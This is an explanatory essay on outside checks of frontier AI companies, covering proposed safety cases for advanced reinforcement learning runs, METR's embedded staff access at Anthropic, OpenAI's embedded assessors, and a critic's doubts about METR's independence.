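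OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, each document would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about the risks like those used in aviation and nuclear power. This could save the checker a lot of work, because it is usually easier to find a hole in an argument than to investigate a system from scratch. But the developer would choose which evidence to present, so a checker who saw only the document could miss whatever the developer left out.

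### Assessors inside the companies

An evaluator who can look around inside a company depends less on what the company chooses to present. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its safety decisions but can't publish all the information behind them, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. METR can examine that information and publish its conclusions.

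According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic gives six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can also remove confidential information, and can ask for delays in publication.

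These arrangements give outsiders a new source of information that is more flexible than a written report, because the assessors can follow up on something that surprises them. No one has yet measured how many problems the assessors find that the companies' own staff would have missed.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the terms came out, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too little independence, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

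The right to publish without a veto partly answers the last objection, because a company that ended the arrangement after a critical report would attract attention. The objection about staff numbers is weaker than it seems, since six people who can choose where to look may learn more than a hundred who read what the company sends them. The objection about social ties is harder to dismiss, because these ties could make an assessor slower to suspect a friend's work, and nobody outside could tell from the published report.

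Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR can describe a dangerous practice at Anthropic, but only the company or a government with the legal power to intervene can stop it.
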